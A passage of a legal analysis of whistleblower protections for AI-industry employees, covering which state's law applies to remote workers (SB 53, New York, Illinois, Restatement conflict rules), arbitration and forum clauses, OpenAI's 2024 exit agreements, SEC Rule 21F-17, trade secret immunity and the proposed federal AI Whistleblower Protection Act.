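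The two executives who decided to fire Saberin were both in Illinois at the time, although one normally worked from his home in California. A human resources employee in California gave "input" and told Saberin the decision. The court held that this was not enough for California law to apply, because the unlawful conduct, if any, was the decision itself, and there was no finding that the California employee had played a substantive part in it. Holland & Hart's *Good News for California Employers with Out-of-State Remote Workers* reports the court's concern that the rule would become unworkable if any minor input from California could trigger the state's law.

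The ruling is less favourable to employers than that title suggests. Fliegel and Simons's *California Court Answers the Question* notes that the court considered both Saberin's residence in Utah and whether the company's conduct had a sufficient connection to California. He might have won if the two executives had been at headquarters when they made their decision.

This test differs from the one in *Ward*, where the Supreme Court rejected a test based on the location of the employer's conduct, calling it "hopelessly indeterminate" for pay statements. A company might decide in one state what goes into a statement, prepare it in another and send it to a third. A firing is easier to locate because particular people decide on it, but they can be in several states on a video call, or travelling, as in Saberin's case. An employer could also arrange for the decision to be made outside California.

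A federal appeals court combined the two approaches in *Kane v. Matson Navigation Company* (9th Cir. 2024), a discrimination case involving a crewman who boarded and left his ship in both Hawaii and California. The court considered where he mainly worked and where the core of the alleged wrong took place. Both were on the high seas, so California law did not apply. The company's California office later sent a letter confirming the firing and barring him from being rehired for two years, but the court considered the letter only "ancillary". The ruling is not binding precedent.

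### Do California's whistleblower laws protect remote staff in other states?

Neither line of cases directly answers the question for whistleblowers. Mayer Brown cautions that whistleblower laws may differ in reach from the arrest-record laws in Saberin's case.

The closest ruling on section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower statute, involved Tayo Daramola, who worked in Montreal for Oracle's Canadian subsidiary. The appeals court rejected his federal claims and held that section 1102.5 did not protect him either (Oncidi, 2024, *Daramola v. Oracle Am., Inc.*). The ruling offers only limited guidance on remote work within the United States, because an evaluator in Austin who is employed directly by a San Francisco company and fired by its executives there has closer ties to California than Daramola had.

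SB 53 is harder to interpret. METR describes the law's protections as covering "California-based employees", and Gantt reads it the same way, but its definition of a covered employee doesn't include that limit. Read literally, the law would protect a Texan who works in Texas for a Texas frontier developer, even if nobody in California was involved in firing her. No court is likely to go that far, so judges will have to infer a geographic limit.

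SB 53's whistleblower chapter might protect only employees who work in California. The chapter is in the Labor Code, and the court in *Ward* observed that many provisions of that code regulate work performed in California. Under this reading, an evaluator working in Austin would have no claim under SB 53. The reading would be easy to apply and would leave other states free to keep their own rules on dismissal.

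The other possible limit is the place of the company's conduct, as in Saberin's case. This limit seems to fit SB 53's purpose better. A pay-statement law protects the worker who receives the statement, but a whistleblower law also protects the public, which may never learn of a danger if employees are afraid to report it. The evaluator's warning is just as useful to Californians whether she tests the model in San Francisco or in Austin. If executives at headquarters can lawfully fire her for it when she works in Austin, they can avoid much of the law by placing safety staff in other states.

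She can also point to SB 53's notice rules, which require developers to inform covered employees who work remotely. The legislature clearly expected some of the people it was protecting to work away from the office. But an evaluator working from home in Oakland is also remote, so the rules do not prove that the legislature was thinking of people in other states.

An employer would answer that Texas has chosen to let companies dismiss workers in these circumstances and that California should respect that choice. But the company could comply with California's law without breaking Texas's, since Texas does not require it to fire anyone. On balance, an out-of-state evaluator has a serious argument under SB 53 if executives in California decided to fire her, and a weak one if they decided elsewhere. She cannot be sure before she reports that a court will agree.

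The location of the job can also matter when the retaliation isn't a firing, such as if the company refuses to promote her to a position in San Francisco because of her report. In *Calabotta v. Phibro*, a discrimination case, the New Jersey Appellate Division held that New Jersey law applied to an Illinois employee's claim that the company had not fairly considered him for a job in New Jersey. A California court could similarly apply California law to the lost promotion, even if it applied Texas law to her firing.

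### New York and Illinois

New York courts have given less weight than California's to where the employer made its decision. In *Hoffman v. Parade Publications* (2010), a manager who worked in Atlanta alleged that a New York publisher had fired him because of his age. Executives made the decision in New York and called him from there. New York's highest court held that the state's discrimination law did not protect him because he had not felt the impact of the decision in New York. In 2024 the same court held that a nonresident could sue over being denied a job located in New York, a ruling similar to New Jersey's on promotions.

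In *Hoffman*, New York's courts declined to extend an important employment law to an out-of-state worker fired from Manhattan. A company would cite that decision to argue that section 740, New York's general whistleblower statute, does not cover remote staff outside the state. The worker could reply that the statute protects the public as well as employees, and that the danger she reports may threaten New Yorkers. The company's argument is stronger because of *Hoffman*, but the case did not interpret section 740, so the question remains open.

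Illinois courts also presume that state statutes do not apply outside Illinois. In *Avery v. State Farm* (2005), the Illinois Supreme Court considered a consumer-fraud claim by policyholders across the country against an insurer headquartered in Illinois. It held that the statute applied only if the relevant events took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois, and that devising a company policy at headquarters was not enough to cover customers in other states. If courts read the Illinois Whistleblower Act the same way, an employee in Indiana would struggle to use it if her only link to Illinois was that managers in Chicago fired her. A company with an employee in Illinois is subject to the Act, but this does not show that the Act protects its employees in other states.

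### When two states' laws could both apply

*Extraterritoriality and Conflict of Laws* (Colangelo, 2022) describes two methods for deciding which law governs an event that crosses borders. Courts apply the presumption against extraterritoriality to federal statutes and choice-of-law rules to state laws. In practice, state courts often use both methods. They may first ask whether their statute reaches the worker, and then whether to apply it when another state's law would give a different result.

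Many states follow the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, a set of principles that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1971. Section 6 tells a court to follow any instruction from its own legislature about which law applies. If there is none, the court weighs several factors:

- the needs of relations between states and between countries;
- the policies of its own state and of any other interested state;
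- the parties' justified expectations;
- the basic policies behind that area of law;
- certainty, predictability and uniformity of result;
- how easily the court can identify and apply the law.

Section 196 gives a more specific rule for employment contracts and other contracts for services. The law of the state where the contract requires most of the work to be done normally applies, unless another state has a more significant relationship to the issue. For the Austin evaluator, that would normally be Texas law.

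But a retaliation claim is usually based on a statute or on a tort, a civil wrong independent of the contract. For torts, courts applying section 145 consider where the injury happened, where the harmful conduct happened, where the parties live or do business, and where their relationship is centred. The Austin evaluator lives in Texas and loses her income there because of a decision made in California, where the company has its headquarters. Their relationship could plausibly be centred in either state. Because the connections are split between the two states, a court has to decide which ones matter most.

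The result can also depend on where the worker sues. Texas, Illinois and Washington courts use the Restatement. California courts ask which state's policy would suffer more if the other state's law applied. Federal courts deciding state-law claims use the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. A worker with a possible SB 53 claim would therefore usually prefer a court in California, where judges are more familiar with the statute and are applying their own state's law.

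### The case in which the company's home state prevailed

*D'Agostino v. Johnson & Johnson* is the best-known case in which an employee who worked elsewhere benefited from the law of the company's home state. Richard D'Agostino, an American living in Switzerland, worked for Johnson & Johnson's Swiss subsidiary, Cilag, under a contract governed by Swiss law. In June 1985 a Cilag executive asked him to approve "consulting fees" for Rudolph Preisig, who led an advisory committee to the Swiss drug-registration authority. D'Agostino suspected a bribe and refused several times. Cilag fired him in July, the day after he refused again at a meeting with his supervisor.

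In *D'Agostino v. Johnson & Johnson, Inc.* (1993), D'Agostino sued the company in New Jersey, alleging that its officers there had directed his firing. Swiss law gave him no claim for wrongful discharge, but New Jersey's court-made law might. The trial judge chose New Jersey law, and the appeal court chose Swiss law. The state's Supreme Court unanimously chose New Jersey law, though Justice O'Hern's opinion called the case "very close".

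The court was concerned with a New Jersey company that had allegedly used the state as a base to order the firing of someone who refused to pay a bribe. It accepted that New Jersey had no interest in regulating Swiss employment as such. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, a federal law against bribing foreign officials, expressed a public policy that Congress meant to apply abroad. The court also thought that bribery in drug registration could affect the health of people in New Jersey. Switzerland had an interest in its employment rules, but no interest in condoning bribery directed from another country.

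D'Agostino still had to prove his account. A Swiss magistrate had investigated the payments and found nothing improper. The New Jersey court said that if officers at headquarters were not involved in the firing, Swiss law would apply and D'Agostino would lose.

A remote AI worker could use much of this reasoning when headquarters orders her dismissal, but the opinion helps her less if the release she reported was lawful. D'Agostino could rely on a federal anti-bribery law that Congress wrote to govern conduct abroad. By contrast, the court said, a researcher would have no claim if her American employer ordered her to do fetal research in Canada that federal law forbids only within the United States, because no American policy would govern the research there. LawAI's tester has no statute comparable to the anti-bribery law. She would have a better argument if headquarters had fired her for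 reporting a breach of the company's safety framework, because SB 53 makes such a breach a violation in California.

The court was also deciding on a court-made claim. It expressly did not suggest that New Jersey's whistleblower statute itself applied outside the state.

Employees lost other cases with similar facts. In *Pratt v. Caterpillar Tractor* (1986), which O'Hern discusses, an employee of Caterpillar's Swiss subsidiary alleged that the company had fired him for refusing to violate the same anti-bribery law. An Illinois appeals court rejected his claim because it did not regard the federal law as Illinois public policy. In *Shamley v. ITT Corp.* (1989), a New Jersey resident had commuted to New York for fourteen years. A federal appeals court applied New York law, which gave him no claim. New Jersey's Supreme Court distinguished his case because no New Jersey company had ordered the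 firing from New Jersey.

New Jersey courts do not generally favor their own state's law. In a case summarized in LexPlug's *Buccilli v. Timby, Brown & Timby*, a New Jersey court applied Pennsylvania law to a paralegal's claims because she had done all her work there. The court reasoned that applying the law of the state where people work makes the rules uniform and predictable for employers and co-workers. In *Calabotta*, the New Jersey court sent the firing claim back for more facts, partly because nobody had established where the company made its decisions. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Out-of-State Workers Can Assert Claims Under New Jersey Anti-Discrimination Law*, the court hinted that Illinois law would probably govern because the employee lost his job in Illinois.

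### Incorporation and the place of the firing decision

The law of a company's state of incorporation governs relations among the company, its directors and its shareholders, but usually not the company's treatment of its employees. Delaware employment law therefore does not apply to a San Francisco developer's staff in California or Texas just because the developer is incorporated in Delaware, and the developer cannot escape California's law by reincorporating in Nevada. Both airlines in the California pay-statement cases were Delaware companies, which did not affect the results.

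The Restatement lists a company's place of incorporation among the relevant contacts in a tort case, but this matters little if the company does nothing else in that state. Incorporation matters more for jurisdiction, since a worker can generally sue a company in the state where it is incorporated. A Delaware court hearing the Austin evaluator's case would still have to decide whether Texas or California law applied.

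Where a company decides to fire someone matters mainly when the workplace is in a different state from the headquarters and the headquarters state has the stronger law. It was important in Saberin's case and in *D'Agostino*, but it did not help the Atlanta manager in *Hoffman*. It matters much less when an employee works in a state that already protects her.

An employee may not know who decided to fire her or where they were. Her dismissal letter may come from a human resources office in one state after executives in two others discussed the firing by phone. Calendar entries, messages and travel records can show who took part, but the company holds most of them, so she may have to sue before she can find out whether California law protects her.

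### Constitutional limits

The Constitution leaves states considerable room to protect workers beyond their borders, as long as the dispute has a real connection to the state. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. The ban affected farmers in other states most, because they raise almost all the pork that Californians eat. The Court refused to adopt a general rule against state laws whose practical effects fall mainly outside the state.

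However, the pork law regulated sales inside California. The Court distinguished it from laws that directly regulate out-of-state transactions between people with no connection to the state. Under a separate line of due process cases, a state must have significant contacts with a dispute before applying its law. The Court applied this requirement leniently in *Allstate v. Hague* (1981). It allowed Minnesota to apply its insurance law after a Wisconsin man died in a Wisconsin road accident, because he had worked in Minnesota, his widow had moved there, and the insurer did business there.

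California could probably protect an evaluator in Austin fired by executives in San Francisco, but its legislature has not clearly chosen to do so. A short amendment could make that choice clear. A California law protecting a Texan fired in Texas by a Texas company would be much harder to defend, even if Californians could use the company's model online.

### One evaluator in different cities

Suppose a safety evaluator works for a large frontier developer headquartered in San Francisco. Her tests show that a new model gives expert-level help in making biological weapons, well beyond what is publicly available. The company releases the model anyway, which breaks no law. She warns her manager in writing, gives the company time to respond, and then reports the danger to a federal agency. Executives in San Francisco fire her because of the report. The company is privately held and has no federal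 contracts, so she has to rely on state law.

| Where she works | Protection under that state's law | Does SB 53 protect her? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | SB 53 | Yes |
| New York | Yes, under section 740 | Unsettled |
| Chicago, before January 1, 2027 | Yes, under the Illinois Whistleblower Act | Unsettled |
| Chicago, from January 1, 2027 | Yes, under the same Act, with added protection from SB 315 | Unsettled |
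| Seattle | Doubtful | Unsettled, and probably her best claim |
| Austin, from home | None | Unsettled, and probably her only claim |

In San Francisco, she is a covered employee reporting a catastrophic risk to a permitted recipient, so SB 53 should protect her. A software engineer in the same office who sent the same report would probably have no protection.

In New York, section 740 covers the evaluator's report, and she has met its requirement to tell her employer first. Section 740 would also protect the engineer, so an employee outside the safety team can be better off in the New York office than at headquarters in San Francisco. The evaluator might also add a claim under SB 53, which has a more favourable rule of proof, but a court could decide that only New York law governs a New York job.

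The Illinois Whistleblower Act already protects a Chicago worker's report, and she will still have to sue under it after SB 315 takes effect in January 2027. If she reports in December 2026 and the company fires her in January, a court might have to decide whether SB 315 covers a report made before it took effect, but the older Act should protect her either way.

A worker in Seattle is in a much weaker position, because the claim created by Washington's courts rarely covers a danger that breaks no law. Her case may therefore depend on whether SB 53 applies to her in Washington.

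Texas law does not protect her, because the company did not ask her to commit a crime. Her only claim is probably under SB 53, and it would help to have evidence that the executives who made the decision were in California. If they made it during a meeting in Austin, her claim would be much weaker. If she worked from Austin but spent several weeks a year at headquarters, she could cite *Sullivan*, especially if she tested the model or made her report during one of those visits. The rules established for overtime pay do not settle how much such visits should count in a whistleblower case.

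The researcher in Atlanta is in nearly the same position. She gains no protection from her company's incorporation in Delaware or its customers in New York. Unless federal law covers her, she must persuade a court that SB 53 applies in Georgia and show that she is a covered employee who reported a catastrophic risk. If she reported a less serious danger, she probably has no claim under any state's law.

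### A Californian who works for a Texas company

Suppose the evaluator works from home in Los Angeles for a frontier developer headquartered in Texas, and executives there fire her. SB 53 should protect her. The court in *Oman* rejected the idea that an out-of-state employer can ignore California's employment laws when its staff are based in California, and SB 53 has no exception for companies headquartered elsewhere. Saberin's case should not bar her claim, because that court was deciding when California law protects people who work outside the state.

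These cases did not interpret SB 53, but it is much more likely to apply to someone who works for a covered developer in California than to someone who works in Austin. The California worker would still do better to sue in California. A Texas court following the Restatement would probably apply California law because she works there, but it could also weigh Texas's policy of letting employers dismiss staff freely.

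If she lived in Los Angeles but spent most weeks working at the company's Texas laboratory, the reasoning in *Ward* would point towards Texas law. The question is harder if she reported the danger from Los Angeles, then transferred to Texas and lost her job there. A court would have to choose between the law of the state where she made the report and the law of the state where the company fired her. The California cases do not resolve this, so an employee who has made a report should get legal advice before accepting a transfer.

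## Can a contract or a trade secret claim take the protection away?

An employer usually cannot make a worker sign away her rights under a whistleblower statute. But a contract can move her case to another state, send it to a private arbitrator, or leave her too afraid to report anything. The company may also be able to sue her under trade secret law for making the report.

### Clauses that choose another state's law or courts

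Courts use default tests to choose between two states' laws. Many employers try to replace these tests with a choice-of-law clause, which names the state whose law will govern, and a forum clause, which names where the worker must bring any case.

Under section 187 of the Restatement, courts normally apply the law that the contract names. There are two main exceptions:

- the chosen state has no substantial relationship to the parties or their agreement, and they had no other reasonable basis for choosing it;
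- applying its law would violate a fundamental policy of another state that has a materially greater interest in the issue and whose law would have governed without the clause.

A company's state of incorporation matters when the contract has a choice-of-law clause, though it hardly matters otherwise. In *Nedlloyd Lines v. Superior Court* (1992), the California Supreme Court treated incorporation in a state as a substantial relationship with that state, so a San Francisco developer incorporated in Delaware can get past the first exception if it chooses Delaware law.

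The second exception should protect the evaluator who works from Los Angeles for a Texas company, even if her contract specifies Texas law. California has a strong policy of protecting whistleblowers, and its law would probably have governed without the clause. But if the Austin evaluator's contract with her San Francisco employer specifies Texas law, her already uncertain claim under SB 53 becomes weaker, because she will struggle to show that California law would otherwise have applied.

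A court could decide that SB 53 does not protect someone who works outside California, even if her contract chooses California law. In *Cotter v. Lyft* (2014), a federal judge in San Francisco held that Lyft drivers in other states could not use California's wage laws, even though the company's terms chose California law, because those laws did not cover work done elsewhere.

If a choice-of-law clause provides only that Texas law governs "this agreement", the worker can argue that her retaliation claim comes from a statute rather than the agreement. New York and Texas courts are more receptive to that argument than California courts.

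In *Atlantic Marine Construction v. U.S. District Court* (2013), a Texas subcontractor sued in Texas even though the forum clause in its contract with a Virginia construction company required suits to be filed in Virginia. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that federal courts should enforce valid forum clauses in all but the most exceptional cases, and should ignore the plaintiff's convenience. The court that receives the transferred case also applies its own state's choice-of-law rules. A Californian whose case is transferred to Texas could therefore lose California's choice-of-law rules as well as a California judge.

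However, the Supreme Court assumed that the clause was valid, and California makes many such clauses voidable. Under section 925 of the Labor Code, an employer may not require someone who mainly lives and works in California to agree, as a condition of employment, to bring California disputes elsewhere or to give up the protection of California law. If the employee objects, a California court hears the case under California law. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, notes that this rule applies wherever the employer has its headquarters. In *DePuy Synthes v. Howmedica* (2022), a federal appeals court held that *Atlantic Marine* does not apply to a clause voided under section 925, because the clause is not valid.

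Section 925 has several gaps. One is that it covers only contracts signed, changed or extended on or after January 1, 2017, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. JD Supra, which publishes lawyers' articles, describes a case in which a court enforced a clause in an older contract that required lawsuits to be filed in Michigan.

The section also excludes an employee whose own lawyer helped negotiate the clause. In *NuVasive v. Miles*, a Delaware court relied on this exclusion to enforce a contract against a California executive. Top AI researchers are among the workers most likely to hire a lawyer to negotiate their pay, and they can lose a protection that their junior colleagues keep if that lawyer also negotiates the choice of law.

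Disputes over shares may also fall outside section 925. In *Grove v. Juul Labs* (2022), a former employee with stock options sued the e-cigarette company, whose corporate charter required certain claims to be brought in Delaware. According to JD Supra (2022), a California appeals court held that section 925 did not void this requirement because the charter was not an employment contract. AI workers often receive much of their pay as equity, so a fired researcher might have to pursue some shareholder claims in Delaware while her retaliation case continued in California.

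### Arbitration

Many employers require workers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. The arbitrator is supposed to apply the same whistleblower statutes, so the worker keeps her legal rights. But she can rarely appeal, and the hearings are private, so if she was fired for warning about a dangerous model, the public may never hear about the model.

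States have little power to stop employers from requiring arbitration. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes arbitration agreements "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" except on grounds that apply to contracts in general, such as fraud. California tried to work around the act with AB 51, a 2019 law that barred employers from requiring arbitration of claims under the Labor Code or the state's discrimination law. The law penalized employers for demanding these agreements but left signed ones enforceable.

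In *Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected this approach two to one. The majority reasoned that punishing employers for making arbitration agreements obstructs the Federal Arbitration Act just as refusing to enforce the agreements would. AB 51 would have covered claims under both of California's main whistleblower provisions, section 1102.5 and SB 53's whistleblower chapter, because both are in the Labor Code.

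SB 53 does not mention private arbitration agreements, and after *Bonta* a state ban on them would probably fail. A frontier developer can therefore probably send a covered employee's lawsuit to arbitration. Section 925 lets a Californian object to arbitration in Texas, but not in San Francisco. She could still ask a court for a temporary order while the arbitration is pending, but California's arbitration rules would require her to show that the arbitrator's award might otherwise be ineffectual. SB 53's test, reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, is easier to meet, but the company would argue that the arbitration rules control.

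She has two other ways to limit the effect of an arbitration agreement. Under *Armendariz v. Foundation Health* (2000), California courts can refuse to enforce an unfair agreement, such as one that limits the remedies a statute provides or makes the worker pay the arbitrator's fees. Also, an agreement between a worker and a company does not bind the government. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002) that a federal agency could sue over a worker's treatment even though he had agreed to arbitrate. The same reasoning should let Connecticut's attorney general enforce SB 5 in court.

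Unlike California, Congress can override the Arbitration Act by passing a later statute. In 2010 it amended Sarbanes-Oxley so that a worker's rights "may not be waived by any agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". The amendment expressly covers arbitration agreements made before the dispute. Employees of Google, and of Anthropic since it went public in November 2026, can therefore insist on going to court if the company retaliates against them for reporting fraud on investors, whatever they signed when they were hired.

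Congress has not consistently banned forced arbitration of whistleblower claims. Federal appeals courts held in *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014) and *Daly v. Citigroup* (2019) that employers can force arbitration of Dodd-Frank retaliation claims, because the 2010 ban that protects Sarbanes-Oxley claims does not cover them. This affects workers at OpenAI and other private companies, who usually have to rely on Dodd-Frank when they report securities fraud. The federal contractor statutes forbid waivers but don't mention arbitration, and in *Robertson v. Intratek Computer* (2020) another appeals court sent a contractor's employee to arbitration. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would ban forced arbitration, as Sarbanes-Oxley does.

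### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI's exit agreement had a confidentiality clause, which barred former employees from revealing private information, and a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticizing the company even on the basis of public facts. The ban on criticism lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach, according to Piper's report as quoted by Futurism. Anyone who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned.

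Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later signed the Right to Warn letter, refused to sign the exit agreement because he wanted to stay free to criticize the company. Sayidali and colleagues put his equity at nearly $2 million, and by his own estimate it made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth. But he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI, so he could publicly call the company reckless but could not freely publish the internal evidence.

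Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). A few days later, Vox published leaked company documents showing that Altman and other executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, and that the company had given some departing staff only a week to sign, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. His signature does not prove that he read the clause. In April 2025, when twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, one former employee accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to staff about what he knew (Fortune, 2025).

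OpenAI backed down on May 23, 2024, promising former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement clauses. According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), a spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" and would remove the clauses from its standard exit paperwork. The release did not cover people whose agreements were mutual, where the company had also promised not to criticize them, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described it as covering a majority of former staff.

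Even after the release, some people were unsure what they could say. One former employee noticed that the release had not clearly lifted the ban on acknowledging the agreement, and asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning the agreement in public.

If Altman was right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the episode shows that such a clause can work without being enforced. A former employee with most of her savings at stake would have had to risk them on an uncertain court ruling. LawAI notes that courts sometimes refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers, but that an agreement can deter people even when a court might not enforce it. OpenAI changed course because of bad publicity, and no court ruled on its agreements.

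On July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to Gary Gensler, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), in support of a formal complaint. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements barred staff from telling the SEC about securities violations and made them give up any right to whistleblower awards, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024). They also alleged that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.

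Senator Chuck Grassley followed up with a letter to Altman on August 1 (Grassley, 2024). He asked how many times since 2023 employees had sought permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had agreed. He also asked for copies of any revised agreements.

### SEC Rule 21F-17

The whistleblowers relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. It forbids anyone from impeding a person's communication with the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A clause can violate the rule even if the company never enforces it.

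The SEC's first case under the rule, in 2015, was against the engineering company KBR. KBR made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a form warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter without the legal department's approval. The SEC didn't know of anyone the form had silenced, but KBR still paid $130,000. In January 2024, a J.P. Morgan company paid $18 million over agreements with its clients.

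In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements made departing staff give up whistleblower awards. One of the allegations against OpenAI is similar.

The rule's main weakness for AI workers is that it protects only communication with the SEC about securities law. A contract that stopped LawAI's tester from telling California's attorney general about a dangerous model would not violate the rule unless it also discouraged her from going to the SEC. Workers generally cannot sue under the rule, so they depend on the SEC to enforce it. Penalties the size of KBR's and Monolith's would matter little to a large AI developer.

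### Does a ban on a "policy" cover a contract?

State laws could protect a wider range of reports from restrictive contracts, but much depends on whether they mention contracts. California's general statute, section 1102.5, forbids employers from adopting or enforcing a "rule, regulation, or policy" that prevents protected reports, but it doesn't mention contracts. LawAI warned that this wording, which an early draft of SB 53 copied, probably would not cover an individual confidentiality agreement that was not part of a broader company policy.

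The warning is fair, but the gap affects fewer people than it seems to. Most technology companies give every new employee the same confidentiality form, which a worker could reasonably call a policy. The gap is more serious for agreements that a company negotiates with one person, often when she is leaving after a dispute.

The final version of SB 53 largely fixes the problem for covered employees. The older wording mentions "policy" but not "contract", which SB 53 adds, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the permitted recipients. It also may not enter into a contract that prevents her from making a report protected by section 1102.5, according to the text on FindLaw.

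These two bans treat old contracts differently. The first prohibits enforcing a contract, so a developer cannot use a 2023 agreement to block a report of catastrophic risk today. The second prohibits only entering into one, so an employee whose 2023 agreement blocks reports of other legal violations has to rely on section 1102.5 itself or on public policy.

Engineers and other staff who are not covered employees still have only the older wording, which does not mention contracts, and SB 53 may have made their position slightly worse. An employer could now argue that legislators added "contract" because "policy" does not cover contracts. Another California law reduces this risk for departing workers. Since 2022, an exit agreement cannot stop a worker from disclosing workplace conduct that she reasonably believes is unlawful, and the employer must give her at least five business days to consult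 a lawyer. This law does not protect disclosures about dangers that are legal.

Illinois's SB 315 copies both of California's bans, but the second is much broader in Illinois. That ban, in Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, prohibits a developer from entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making any disclosure protected by the state's Whistleblower Act. The Whistleblower Act protects reports of substantial and specific dangers, so the ban covers contracts that would block warnings about dangers much less serious than a catastrophe. SB 315 sets no penalty for breaking the ban and gives workers no right to sue over it. Workers would mainly use the ban as a defence if the company sued them for breach of contract.

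Connecticut's SB 5, which the General Assembly passed, also restricts contracts, but in a different way. It forbids a developer from having a contract that lets it punish an employee for a protected report. Confidentiality agreements rarely include such a term. They usually just forbid disclosure, and the company can then sue anyone who breaks them. An agreement like OpenAI's would be easier to challenge, because taking back vested equity looks like a penalty. But the act uses "otherwise penalize" only for reports of legal violations. For reports of danger, it refers to contracts that let managers or certain colleagues "discipline or retaliate".

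New York's RAISE Act does not ban restrictive contracts. But Section 740 forbids employers to penalize former employees for protected reports, so a worker could argue that canceling her equity because she told a public body about a danger is illegal retaliation.

None of these contract bans would clearly have solved Kokotajlo's problem. He wanted to speak to the public, and the California and Illinois bans cover reports to officials, managers and certain colleagues. A developer could still ask departing staff never to criticize it publicly, provided the agreement left them free to make protected reports. California's and Illinois's AI laws also refer to "covered employees" and don't mention former employees. A developer could argue that a worker loses all protection from an exit agreement after her last day. The worker's best answer is that she was still a covered employee when she signed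 it.

### Trade secrets and reports of danger

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information secret. LawAI points out that if the law protected every disclosure about powerful models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights and research methods by hiring its staff. Developers would have less reason to invest in research. Disclosure can also be dangerous, because a detailed public account of how a model helped to design a biological weapon could help someone else design one.

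A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Safety test results could qualify if they reveal how a model works or what a competitor would need to fix. A company can sue an employee who wrongly discloses a trade secret, whether or not the employee signed a confidentiality agreement, and the employee can also face criminal charges.

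Since 2016 federal law has given whistleblowers some immunity. Under section 1833(b) of title 18 of the United States Code, a person is not liable under federal or state trade secret law for a disclosure that meets both of these conditions:

- she makes it in confidence to a federal, state or local government official, or to a lawyer;
- she makes it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

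She can also put the information in a lawsuit if she files it under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. The immunity covers contractors and consultants, including freelance testers whom SB 53 leaves out. It does not cover disclosures to journalists.

LawAI's tester has no violation to suspect, so she doesn't meet the second condition, just as she wouldn't be covered by a violation-based whistleblower law. She could send the results to the state attorney general, as SB 53 allows, and still not have the federal immunity.

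SB 53's whistleblower chapter, unlike section 1102.5, has no exception for trade secrets, so she could also argue that the company may not punish her with a lawsuit for a report that SB 53 protects. But California cannot grant immunity from a federal trade secret claim. Against that claim, she would have to argue that her disclosure was not wrongful, because the company had no right to demand secrecy about a report that state law protects. That argument is sensible, but she would have to make it after the company had sued her.

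Even a worker who suspects a violation may have to defend herself in court for some time. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents from its offices and given them to his lawyer. He invoked the immunity, but a federal judge refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the facts did not yet establish that he met the immunity's conditions. A worker who copies thousands of files when a few would support her report will find it harder to show that reporting was her only purpose.

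The immunity also applies only to trade secret law. A company might still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, and the worker would then have to rely on one of the contract bans or the courts' public policy rule.

Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that cover confidential information, or refer in them to a policy document that does. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who wasn't given this notice in a federal trade secret case. Whistleblower Network News reported that the law firm representing the OpenAI whistleblowers listed this statute among those that the company's agreements might have violated.

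The state AI laws give workers more chances to meet the immunity's second condition. Suppose the tester also learns that her company, a large developer in California, skipped a test it had promised in its published safety framework. That is a suspected violation of SB 53, and she can confidentially give the attorney general the information needed to investigate it. If she has only the danger to report, she is safer warning a manager first, because an internal report keeps the secret inside the company. If she then goes to an official, she can reduce the risk by describing what the model can do without handing over the prompts, code or weights.

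## What would the proposed federal law protect?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Congress has not passed, would protect private-sector workers in every state who report that someone failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Supporters usually describe the bill as protecting anyone who reports such a danger, but its narrower wording could leave some early warnings unprotected.

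### Who the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), bill S. 1792, would cover employees and independent contractors, both current and former. The original bill already lists contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues credit a later version with adding them.

The bill would protect workers outside safety roles too. An engineer who came across test results while repairing a database would have the same rights as the tester who produced them, whereas SB 53 would protect only the tester for reporting a danger. The bill would also forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", so a company could not blacklist a former researcher for talking to a regulator, and probably could not cancel her vested equity for it.

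The bill defines employers broadly, to include anyone who pays for work and takes part in commerce or an activity that affects commerce. It sets no minimum for revenue, staff or computing power. It covers the use of AI as well as its development, so a nurse could qualify for protection if she reported that her hospital was ignoring dangerous errors by a diagnostic system.

The bill's definition of an "artificial system" excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors and map navigation. A company that built a powerful chatbot into its office software might argue that this exclusion applies. However, a worker could instead rely on one of the bill's five definitions of AI, "a set of techniques, including machine learning", which does not use the term "artificial system".

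### Why the worker's state would not matter

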